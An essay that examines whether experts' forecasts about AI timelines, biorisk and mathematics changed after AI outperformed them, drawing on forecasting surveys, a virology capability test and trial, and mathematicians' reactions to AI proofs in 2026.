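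The experts are also an imperfect comparison group, because many of them write software and AI was getting better at that too. A fairer test would match superforecasters with experts who gave the same answer in 2025 and see which group changed its forecasts more. Another test would compare the computer scientists and industry staff, whose daily work AI was taking over fastest, with the economists and policy researchers. The institute has the data for both tests, but its summary of the repeated question reports only one figure for all experts.

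### The AGI question is new

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute's post about this wave, gives median AGI dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Despite the title, these medians don't show a change in anyone's timeline. They are the survey's first AGI dates, since none of the questions in the first three waves asks for one, and the post doesn't compare the 2026 answers with any earlier ones.

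The rise in expected impact from AI doesn't show that forecasts of when AGI will arrive have changed. Superforecasters expect AGI three years earlier than experts do, yet they expect slightly less impact from AI by 2040.

In the first wave, the question closest to a timeline was about three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can surpass the best human minds, no freelance software engineer can outperform it, and it compresses years of research into days, weeks or months. In the slow scenario, it is a capable assistant. Panellists forecast what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. In spring 2026 the institute asked a different question, when the rapid scenario would arrive, and the post does not compare the two.

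When the institute does repeat the AGI question, answers could change because panellists interpret it differently. They are forecasting the year in which more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so their answers depend partly on how they expect colleagues to use the word. The post's main text also requires AI to beat a professional at the 90th percentile, while a footnote refers to "the top human performance". A panellist who applied the first standard one year and the second the next could give a later date without having changed her mind about AI.

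News can also arrive during a survey. When the spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the best AI system on a test run by the research group METR could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours, with 80% success. The median expert expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a new Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours. Panellists who answered in those last three days could have known about this result, but the published averages combine their answers with the earlier ones.

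Murphy and colleagues planned to repeat old questions starting in the panel's second year, which began in June 2026, but the two waves after the AGI question don't seem to repeat any. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth, which ended on 7 July. Neither reports a change in any individual's answer.

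The ninth wave records how much experts think their risk estimates ought to depend on AI's progress. The median expert puts the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If being outperformed by an AI system persuades an expert with those views to move 20 percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one, she should raise her risk estimate by 0.2 × (10 − 2), or 1.6 percentage points.

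### A forecast that events overtook

The panel's forecasts about mathematics are the best ones to collect again. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and only one had been solved by 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert in August and September 2025 gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Experts disagreed widely. For 2030, the most confident quarter gave at least 50% and the least confident quarter gave 10% or less.

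In November 2026 a proof made with AI solved one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis, but this doesn't yet settle the forecast. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains the conditions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The Clay Institute must accept the solution, which it will not do until at least two years after publication in a suitable outlet. If AI only assisted, five specialists would also have to agree that its contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. A proof published early in 2027 could therefore count from early 2029, in time for the 2030 deadline. But the one earlier solution took seven years to be accepted, and a similar wait would miss the deadline.

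Mayland cut his own forecast for 2027 to 2% because, under the two-year rule, a proof would have had to be published by the end of 2025. The median expert's 10% is hard to reconcile with that rule. Many of the experts were probably thinking about when AI would solve the problem and ignoring when the Clay Institute would accept the solution. If so, they gave a proof by the end of 2027 about a one-in-ten chance, and one arrived within 15 months of the survey. That doesn't show that their forecast was unreasonable, but the proof should have surprised most of them.

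The panellists' written reasons suggest that those who doubted AI on theoretical grounds have the most to reconsider. Confident forecasters often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his team was close to solving one of the problems. Mayland, who gave 40% for 2030, calls that statement the biggest influence on his forecast. Some doubters relied on the slow historical record of one solution in 25 years, and they can treat the proof as an unusually early success. Others argued that the current kind of AI matches patterns and cannot produce the new concepts such a proof requires. They have to explain how such a system managed it, or show that people supplied the concepts.

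The institute could ask the same people again and compare their new reasons with their old ones. It has not published a second forecast on the question, and its tenth survey wave closed four months before the proof.

### Three surveys of AI researchers

The longest record of changes in forecast dates comes from surveys of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each survey produced a year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and another for every occupation.

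| Survey | Respondents | Whom they contacted | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Authors at two leading conferences | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | Authors at the same two conferences | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Authors at six leading conferences and journals | 2047 | 2116 |

Over the first six years, the date by which experts expected AI to be able to do every task moved by only one year, even though AI systems had beaten top professionals at poker and begun to write fluent prose. It then moved 13 years closer between one survey and the next. ChatGPT was released in that interval, and for many researchers it must have been the first AI system that could do part of their own job. That fits the idea that being outperformed changes forecasts. But GPT-4, a rush of investment and two open letters about the dangers of AI came in the same months, and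 the surveys can't separate the effects of these events.

The forecast date for automating every occupation moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, while AI was taking on more human work, and then 48 years earlier in about a year. It is hard to think of anything that happened to the job market that would justify either change, which is a reason not to read much into any of these shifts.

Part of the shift in 2023 could come from who answered. The surveys drew a fresh sample each time, and the last one added four new venues. If researchers at the two original conferences still said 2060 and those at the new venues said 2040, the overall date would move earlier even if nobody had changed their mind. The field was also growing fast, and people who join it after a breakthrough may be more impressed by AI than those already in it. Murphy and colleagues also note that the researchers who replied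 in 2016 had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than those who didn't, and that researchers like these tended to give earlier dates.

Question wording is a less likely explanation for the 13-year difference because each survey used both question formats, although the later surveys changed some questions slightly.

When Murphy and colleagues listed the surveys in the series in November 2025, the 2023 survey was the newest. The series therefore doesn't cover the period when AI matched leading virologists and reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad.

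### The same people, three years later

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, is one of the two earlier analyses that followed individuals. In late 2019, the researchers again contacted people who had taken part in a 2016 survey. Among those who answered both times, the group's forecast for the year by which machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2062 to 2076.

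These surveys give a clear figure for only one within-person change in timelines. Over three years of rapid progress, the forecast date moved 14 years later. Zhang and colleagues found that the change was not statistically significant, probably because so few people had answered twice, so it does not show that AI researchers had become more sceptical. Still, it is some evidence against the assumption that experts who watch AI improve must bring their AGI dates forward.

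The full 2019 sample, which included many new people, gave 2060 for a slightly different milestone, almost exactly the same date as the full 2016 sample. Respondents did bring forward their dates for several nearer milestones. They had apparently become more optimistic about what AI would do soon, but kept roughly the same date for when it could do everything. A translator might similarly bring forward her forecast for translation without changing her forecast for when AI could run a company.

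The other analysis, by Zach Stein-Perlman and Grace in 2022, also matched researchers to their 2016 answers. Neither analysis provides much evidence about the effect of being personally outperformed by AI. In 2019, at least, no AI system could do an AI researcher's job, so something other than being outperformed at their own work changed those researchers' forecasts.

### Forecasters who show their working

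A survey can show that a forecast changed without showing why. The AI Futures Project, a small group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its forecasts on a published model, so the reasons for its revisions are easier to identify.

Late in 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its old model had, mainly because the group had changed its modelling and now expected AI to speed up AI research less in the years before full automation. Three months later the group moved its forecasts earlier again. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. Both forecasts are for an "automated coder", meaning AI good enough that a company building AGI would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for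 software.

The first two reasons on the group's list are a switch to a new version of METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, and results from newly tested models. Only the second is new evidence about what AI can do. The first is a change in measurement, which can shift a forecast date just as rewording a survey question can. Because the group wrote down both reasons, a critic can put the old measure back into the model and see how much of the change disappears. Nobody can do the same with the 0.20-level shift in the LEAP experts' forecasts.

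These forecasters may have had feelings about AI that the list doesn't include, and a stated median is still partly a judgement. But their shift shows that a timeline can move by about a year and a half in three months without anyone losing a contest to an AI. If a programmer on a survey panel had brought her date forward by 18 months over the same period, just after a coding model outperformed her, it would be easy to attribute the whole change to that defeat.

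### Nobody asked who had lost

None of these surveys recorded whether AI had outperformed the person answering. The institute knows each LEAP panellist's profession, but that is a poor substitute, because one economist may have watched a model write a better referee report than hers while another may have hardly used AI.

Future surveys could easily ask panellists whether an AI system has outperformed them at work in their own specialty and, if so, when. The April and May 2026 survey already provides a dated AGI forecast from each respondent. Panellists whom AI outperforms after that survey could be compared with those it has not outperformed, although the two groups would not be randomly assigned.

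Noise is the harder problem. If individual answers to the impact question keep varying by about 0.9 of a level, reliably detecting an extra shift of 0.2 among outperformed experts would take roughly 300 of them and 300 experts who had not been outperformed. LEAP's first three waves had 339 experts in all. Detecting an extra shift of half a level would take only about 50 in each group, so the panel could detect a large effect of being outperformed on expected impact, but would probably miss one the size of the average change it has already recorded.

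## Did biologists raise their risk estimates when AI matched virologists?

Unlike those surveys, one study in biology asked experts beforehand how far they would change their minds if AI beat a profession at a named test. In the winter of 2024–25, biologists and biosecurity experts said how much such a result would raise their estimate of the risk of an epidemic, and within months an AI model had produced the result. Nobody seems to have asked the same people afterward whether they had raised their estimate. Some months later, a different panel answered nearly the same question about the risk. Its median estimate was 0.3%, the same as the first panel's before anyone knew about the AI result.

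### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, developed the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety and university researchers. It has 322 multiple-choice questions, many with images, about troubleshooting virology lab work. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 virologists helped develop the questions. Many drew on niche problems from their own work, and they tried to avoid questions that a web search would easily answer.

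The comparison was fair to the human experts. Each answered questions from their own subfield, none of which they had written or reviewed, and could use the internet. eWeek reported that they averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them on questions in their own specialties. AI Frontiers puts o3 at the 95th percentile. The experts' low average reflects a harsh format, in which a person gets credit for a question only by selecting all the correct answers.

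Of the earlier models, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, did better than 53% of the experts, and its successor o1 did better than 89%. So AI had probably overtaken the typical virologist before the first panel gave its forecasts, although no one had yet published the comparison.

Models have since improved a good deal. In April 2026, SecureBio found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52%, making it the second model, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outperform every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% with some of its safeguards switched off, and about the same on a revised version of the test that leaves less room for shortcuts.

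### What the first panel said it would do

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%. The researchers then described thirteen capabilities AI might turn out to have and asked for a new estimate for each. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if a test in early 2026 showed AI matching the best of five teams of virologists. The generalists gave similar answers.

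o3 reached this level years before most participants expected. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, thought models had probably also met a second of the thirteen conditions by then, by giving strong long-form answers to questions about biological threats.

The experts gave their forecasts between December 2024 and February 2025, without knowing that Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, one of the study's co-authors, was already testing models for the ability in question. Their forecasts were for a hypothetical case, and nobody had yet asked them about AI's actual performance. When the study came out in July, TIME ran the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict", which wrongly suggests that the experts had looked at today's AI and raised their estimates.

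An expert who meant both answers, though, should have raised her estimate fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, when she heard about o3. Her 0.3% already allowed for some chance that AI would pass by early 2026. If she put that chance at 10%, her estimate for a world in which AI had not passed must have been about 0.17%, since 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17% is about 0.3%. She could not have put the chance above 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%, so she must have thought an early pass unlikely.

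Of the 46 experts, 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity alone and 17% in laboratory biology alone. The panel was not made up of virologists, so for many of its members, AI had presumably beaten people in a neighbouring field rather than them personally.

### What the second panel forecast

The second panel's forecasts accompanied a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on the work needed to produce a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use leading AI models, including o3, with their safety filters off. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%).

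The 77 forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed had expected far more successes. Their median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group, which would have meant about 21 successes with AI instead of four. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

The virologists mostly overestimated the novices. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it. So the specialists whose profession AI had just beaten on a test expected it to help the least in practice. There were only 17 virologists, so the difference may not mean much.

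The panel's median estimate of outbreak risk fell slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%, but responses varied considerably among its members. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. If those who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

It isn't clear that the trial caused the fall in risk estimates. The estimates were closer together the second time, probably in part because participants had seen one another's forecasts. That alone can't explain why they fell, because if people had simply moved towards the middle of the group, about as many would have gone up as down. Surprise at the results doesn't explain the fall well either. Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately, and six of them lowered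 their risk estimates, as did 20 of the other 50, which is 40% of each group. If learning that AI helped less than expected were the main cause, the less accurate forecasters should have lowered their estimates more often. This is only a hint, because the groups were small and even the accurate forecasters may have overestimated how much the models would help.

### Why was the estimate still 0.3%?

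The second panel's starting figure is harder to explain than its small fall. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, first contacted the institute about it in August 2025, four months after o3's result. The first panel's condition had therefore already been met, yet the second panel's starting median was 0.3%, not the 1.5% the first panel had forecast under that condition. The starting median may have been only 0.2%, because the post by Parry and colleagues gives 0.3% for all 77 participants in its main text, but a footnote gives 0.3% for the 65 who answered twice and 0.2% for the full group.

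Chance could account for some of the gap. The middle half of the 77 estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Because the estimates varied so much, another 77 similar people might have produced a median anywhere from roughly 0.05% to 0.5%, still well below the first panel's 1.5%. But that figure also has a margin of error, since it comes from only 46 people.

The two studies also defined the event slightly differently, but that can't explain the puzzle and even makes it worse. The second panel had to count any human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Any epidemic deadly enough for the first definition is also deadly enough for this one, so the second panel's estimate should, if anything, have been higher.

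Perhaps the second panel was less worried to begin with. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a sceptical post on a discussion forum, points out that the institute invited about 1,500 experts to the first study and warned that it could take 5 to 15 hours, and that only 46 finished it. People willing to spend that long on the subject may be unusually worried about it. If the second panel's estimates started at a fifth of the first panel's, its members might have said 0.06% before o3's result and 0.3% after it. They would have updated exactly as the first panel said it would, and the published figures would look the same.

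Nobody can rule this out without earlier answers from the second panel, but another pair of answers counts against it. Participants in both studies answered a question about a world in which AI had given many novices real practical ability.

| What respondents assumed | First panel's experts | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best virology team on the test | 1.5% | Already true |
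| Half of novices succeed at the practical work | 1.25% | 1.3% |

The practical work was producing influenza virus in the first study and completing the trial's core tasks in the second, although most of the second panel thought success at one would be closely correlated with success at the other. If the second panel's risk estimates had all been five times lower than the first panel's, its answer in the last row would have been about 0.25%, but it gave almost the same figure as the first panel.

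Another possibility is that the second panel hadn't heard about o3's result. Parry and colleagues don't report asking, so we can't tell. The result had been in the news, and biosecurity experts had a professional reason to notice it, but a superforecaster who usually works on elections might have missed it. Still, the panel must already have thought AI was of some use in biology, because its median forecasts had AI more than doubling the success rate of complete beginners. People who believed that and still put the risk at 0.3% probably wouldn't have raised it to 1.5% after hearing about a test score.

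Safeguards might also have kept the number down, but they explain at most part of the gap. The first panel's experts said that if AI enabled half of non-experts to produce influenza virus, certain protections would bring the risk back from 1.25% to 0.4%, which is close to the second panel's estimate. But those protections included a legal requirement that companies making genetic material screen their customers and orders, and TIME noted in July 2025 that no such requirement existed. The AI companies' own safeguards also do little about models that anyone can download and modify. One of these, DeepSeek-R1, scored 38.6% on the virology test, far above the average expert.

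That leaves two explanations that are easy to confuse. When the first panel imagined AI matching top virologists, it may have pictured a system that could do much else. o3 then passed the test, and the world looked much as it had before. An expert could reasonably have concluded that the test was a poorer guide than they had thought, because a model can score well without the other abilities that people with that score usually have. Reaching the same conclusion only because the result was unwelcome would have been reclassification. The risk estimates look identical in both cases, so only written reasons could distinguish them.

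The other possibility is that the 1.5% was never a good forecast of what the experts would believe. The table gives some support for this. An AI passing a written test is only a warning that it might help novices do dangerous work, so the experts' risk estimate should have been clearly higher if half of all novices actually succeeded at that work. Yet the first panel gave 1.5% if AI passed the test and 1.25% if the novices succeeded, a difference too small to matter with 46 people. Novices succeeding in large numbers would surely also be a sign of faster progress than an early pass on the test, so expecting more progress by 2028 doesn't explain these estimates.

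The 1.5% may have come from the way the questions were presented. Experts who had just written down 0.3% then read thirteen descriptions of alarming new abilities, and each may have seemed to call for a visibly higher number. They would feel much less pressure to raise their estimates when one of those abilities arrived in real life, among a lot of other news. If so, an expert who stayed at 0.3% in 2025 would have contradicted her earlier forecast but might well have been right to, because the 1.5% was too high.

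This explanation fits the numbers better than the others, though the evidence for it is indirect. If it is correct, researchers can't use statements like "I would go to 1.5% if AI did this" to measure how people respond when AI does it.

### Passing a test and helping a beginner

The trial shows the gap between test scores and practical help unusually clearly. o3 outscored nearly all the virologists who took the test, but novices who had access to o3 and other models did no better on the core tasks than people with only the internet.

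A test like this measures whether a model gives the right answer when an expert has written the question. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners can't write such questions. They may also not notice a bad answer that an expert would spot. The novices' experience fits that account. In one of the tasks the models often made mistakes, and although the AI group asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group, they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

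Among people with access to AI, heavy users were also not significantly more likely to succeed at the one task with enough successes to test this.

The trial tested novices, so it provides little evidence about the risk from trained biologists, who could judge the models' answers and use them. For that risk, the test score may be the better guide. An expert who thinks any attack would come from amateurs therefore has good reason to give the trial more weight, while one who worries about skilled people has less reason to be reassured by it. Neither study measures whether anyone wants to cause an epidemic, which is another reason risk estimates needn't rise in step with test scores.

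The trial is also weaker evidence of safety than its headline result suggests. It compared four successes with five, and so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, more people reached the stage with AI than without it. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have slightly reduced the chance of success or considerably increased it, but they probably did not increase it fivefold. A modest reduction in estimated risk, like the second panel's, is a reasonable response to this result, but a large one would not have been.

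The trial also tested how using AI changes people's opinions of it. Participants who worked with the models thought them less helpful in the last week than in the second, while those without access came to believe more strongly that AI would have helped them. The trial assigned participants to these groups at random, which a survey of experts cannot do. However, the participants were mostly undergraduates, AI had not outperformed them at anything they were trained in, and nobody asked them about AGI. The result is still a counterexample to the idea that working closely with AI always leaves people more impressed by it.

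### The survey that would settle it

TIME reported in July 2025 that the institute planned to survey the original experts again to see whether their estimates had risen as the experts had predicted. It does not seem to have published the results by December 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard in September with forecasts on topics including biological risk. These forecasts come from AI models, which can update them every week, so they can't show whether a biologist who said 0.3% in January 2025 changed her mind.

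If a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the second panel's median estimate of outbreak risk would be 0.7%. The panel didn't expect that result. Its median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat, which is very little improvement given how fast scores on the virology test have climbed. If someone repeats the trial and the novices do well, Parry and colleagues will again be able to compare what people said they would believe with what they then believe.

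Going back to the first panel would be cheaper and wouldn't need many people, because the experts predicted a fivefold rise in risk. In the large survey panel described earlier, the effect of defeat could be so small that detecting it would take hundreds of people. If only 20 of the original 46 experts replied and 15 of them had raised their estimates, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The institute would also have to ask whether they had heard of o3's result and what they made of it, since an expert who hadn't heard would still answer 0.3%, as would one who had heard but didn't think it mattered.

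## What did mathematicians forecast before and after AI overtook them?

Mathematicians could hardly have missed what AI did in 2026, whereas biosecurity experts could have missed o3's result on the virology test. In sixteen months, AI went from matching the best school pupils to proving the most famous conjecture in mathematics. Several mathematicians publicly made forecasts along the way, in bets, interviews and blog posts. These sources favour people who like to speak in public, but some of the forecasts included dates or odds and can already be checked against what happened.

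### From the olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

The main results came in this order:

- July 2025: systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- 20 May 2026: an OpenAI model disproves the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs among a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart.
- July 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable finds a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, about when certain algebraic maps can be reversed, in three or more dimensions.
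- 1 August 2026: OpenAI announces that a version of its next model, Astra, has solved ten major open problems.
- 8 September 2026: OpenAI announces a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. It is the first Millennium Prize Problem to fall to AI.
- 6 October 2026: OpenAI releases some 700 results at once, including a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.
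- 20 November 2026: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, found with Claude.

Accounts of the October release differ slightly. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the journalist Williams (2026) counts 706 significant results, while in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) counts 722 manuscripts.

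*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes the hypothesis as the claim that prime numbers look random but never stray too far from the pattern mathematicians expect on average. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, instead of publishing an ordinary paper. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed the proof by running several checking programs on the code.

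### Litt gave up a bet years early

The best-documented change of mind is that of Daniel Litt, a number theorist at the University of Toronto. In March 2025 he mocked predictions that AI would soon be better than people at everything, and the argument that followed led to a bet with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Besiroglu staked $250 that by 2030 an AI would be able to write, by itself, number theory papers that Litt judged as good as those in the 2025 *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top journals. Litt staked $750 that it wouldn't.

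He could lose three times as much as he could win, so the bet was worth taking only if he thought AI had less than a 25% chance.

In July 2025 Litt said a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not clearly on the horizon. By February 2026 he expected to lose the bet. In August, days after OpenAI announced its ten results, he conceded. No AI had yet written the required paper, but he thought one would very soon.

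He had gone from under 25% to over 50% by February, three months before AI solved the first of the famous problems, so the dates don't support the Be Giant headline that he "suddenly" changed his mind. Anyone who asked him only in March 2025 and August 2026 would have attributed far too much of the change to the August results.

His update was large. If "very soon" means a 95% chance by 2030, his odds rose from at most 1/3 to 19, so the evidence he saw had a combined likelihood ratio of at least 57. But his forecasts were about mathematics, and the mistake he says he made is a reason not to apply the update to AGI. He had imagined that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. The models turned out to be very good at a "fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do, and to make up for missing human skills with superhuman knowledge.

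Someone who shared Litt's old view and gave AGI within ten years a 20% chance might have thought an AI-written *Annals* paper 90% likely if AGI was that near and 20% likely if it wasn't. Such a paper should then raise her forecast to 53%. Once she learns that a model can write one without most of a mathematician's abilities, she may decide that the paper was 70% likely even if AGI wasn't near. It then raises her forecast to only 24%. Litt's experience suggested that AI would master mathematics sooner than he had thought, but also that its mastery of parts of mathematics is weaker evidence about everything else.

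His later writing is also about the profession. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) assumes that AI will become robustly superhuman at the subject, as the organisers of a workshop at OpenAI had asked participants to do for the sake of discussion. In his scenario, progress stalls anyway. By 2027, mathematicians build careers by having AI pick conjectures and settle them, in papers that nobody reads. From 2029, the models start to build theories as well, and it is unclear who is engaging with the work or training the next generation. He calls this a scenario to avoid, not a prediction, and describes himself as an optimist.

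### Tao foresaw the co-author but not the Riemann proof

In 2023 the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that AI would be a reliable co-author in mathematical research by 2026. AI reached that level on schedule, so he had little reason to revise his forecast.

He made another good forecast in July 2026, in a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. According to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he said that mathematics was very close to having a major result that computers had verified and no human could explain. The Riemann proof, which arrived four months later, roughly fit that description. According to UCLA's *Has AI cracked a 167-year-old math mystery?*, his reaction was that digesting the proof would take time and that a human collaborator could help.

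Yet only about a month before the proof, Tao had suggested that AI might help to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2050. If that was his median forecast, 24 years away, and the chance of a proof was the same every year, then the chance was about 3% a year, or one in 400 for any particular month. This figure probably overstates his surprise, because he may have made the remark in passing rather than as a considered forecast, and because someone who expects AI to advance in jumps can hold the same median while giving the next few months a better chance.

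Few other forecasters did well. In June 2026, the median forecast from 17 people on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. The question required an AI to solve one unaided and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. Metaculus' estimate for the Riemann hypothesis itself was 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that this estimate had been in the 2040s as recently as July, and that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date. Claude put the probability of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%. Williams reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

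In a March 2026 interview, Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure a proof needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. An AI can be an excellent co-author without supplying either, which may explain why Tao foresaw AI co-authors but not this proof. Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes an argument that descends from an older method for a related problem and draws on a very wide range of existing number theory. That sounds more like a new connection than a new type of mathematics. Alpöge also says that heguided the work to the right starting point before Claude overtook him, so it isn't obvious which of them made the connection. Mathematicians will have to read the proof to find out whether Tao was wrong about the problem or about AI.

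The computer scientist Scott Aaronson did better by refusing to name a date. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls a dinner on 19 November at which someone asked whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years off. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things anymore. If the hypothesis is true, all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line. Mathematicians had long known that these zeros lie less than 1/2 away from the line, and AI had already lowered that bound to 3/8. The next morning Aaronson woke to news of the full proof, which, according to Alpöge's timeline, had been finished three days before the dinner.

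### Was Tsimerman more worried after AI caught up?

The Canadian mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, perhaps the highest honour in mathematics, in July 2026. At the winners' press conference he announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. The next day he told Understanding AI he was "quite confident" that AI would very soon become robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do.

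Tsimerman's concern about AI came before it overtook his field, which suggests that being overtaken did not drive him to change career. His paper on ways AI could cause human extinction dates from 2025, when AI's great mathematical achievement was to match talented teenagers. One reason he spoke up when he did was that the medal brought him publicity, which he wanted to use to direct people into AI safety.

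His concern may still have grown, if he thinks that progress in mathematics also brings dangerous abilities closer. We can't tell from his new job whether he thinks this. His forecast about mathematics might be enough to explain the move, because a mathematician gives up less by leaving if AI is about to do what mathematicians do. To find out whether being overtaken changed his risk estimate, we would need his probability for the same event from before and after May 2026.

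### Losing on your own problem

Early in 2026, Claude solved a problem that Donald Knuth, one of the founders of computer science, had been working on for several weeks. In a note called *Claude's Cycles*, Knuth wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI. He was evidently impressed, but that statement is not a forecast of what AI will do.

Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, was working with Alpöge on a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but OpenAI announced one first, on 8 September. The pair had released a result on the related Euler equations the day before. Buckmaster wrote in a statement that mathematics had reached its "Deep Blue–Kasparov" moment. Six weeks later, Buckmaster (2026), in *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, wrote that the field was changing faster than at any point in its history. He still expected today's graduate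 students and postdocs to shape its future, and he asked older colleagues to protect younger mathematicians' ideas and recognise their contributions.

The comparison with Kasparov isn't perfect. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) points out that Go players could keep competing with one another after AlphaGo, whereas a theorem stays proved. A mathematician's defeat is more final in that respect, but mathematicians can also improve on the AI's result. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes solution than OpenAI's, though hardly anyone noticed because of the other announcement that day.

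Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" on the Riemann hypothesis. He was delighted, and called what he had seen the dawn of something far greater across science. He gave no date for this forecast, and he works for the company that made Claude.

### "We'll redefine what are technical details"

Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who won a Fields Medal at the same congress as Tsimerman, made nearly the opposite forecast. He said AI would help mathematicians, not replace them. People would come up with new theories, ideas and frameworks, and AI would work out some of the technical details. He said AI would get stronger, "but then we'll redefine what are technical details."

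Jordan Ellenberg described this kind of reclassification in his 2014 book *How Not to Be Wrong*. He wrote of calculations that used to count as research: "once your laptop can do it, it's not mathematics anymore." If machines took over much of today's research, he expected mathematicians to reclassify it as "computation" and move on. Deng therefore didn't invent the idea to excuse a defeat. The habit has also served mathematicians well, because they found harder problems after computers took over arithmetic and again after computers took over algebraic manipulation.

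Deng's forecast that AI will only do technical details can't be proved wrong if mathematicians can later call whatever AI does a technical detail. But his list of what people will keep is testable. If an AI built a theory that mathematicians then adopted, that would contradict what he said in July 2026, whatever anyone called it afterwards. Ellenberg allowed for an exception in which machines completely surpass human mental powers and end civilisation, but he didn't address the possibility that they surpass mathematicians and civilisation carries on.

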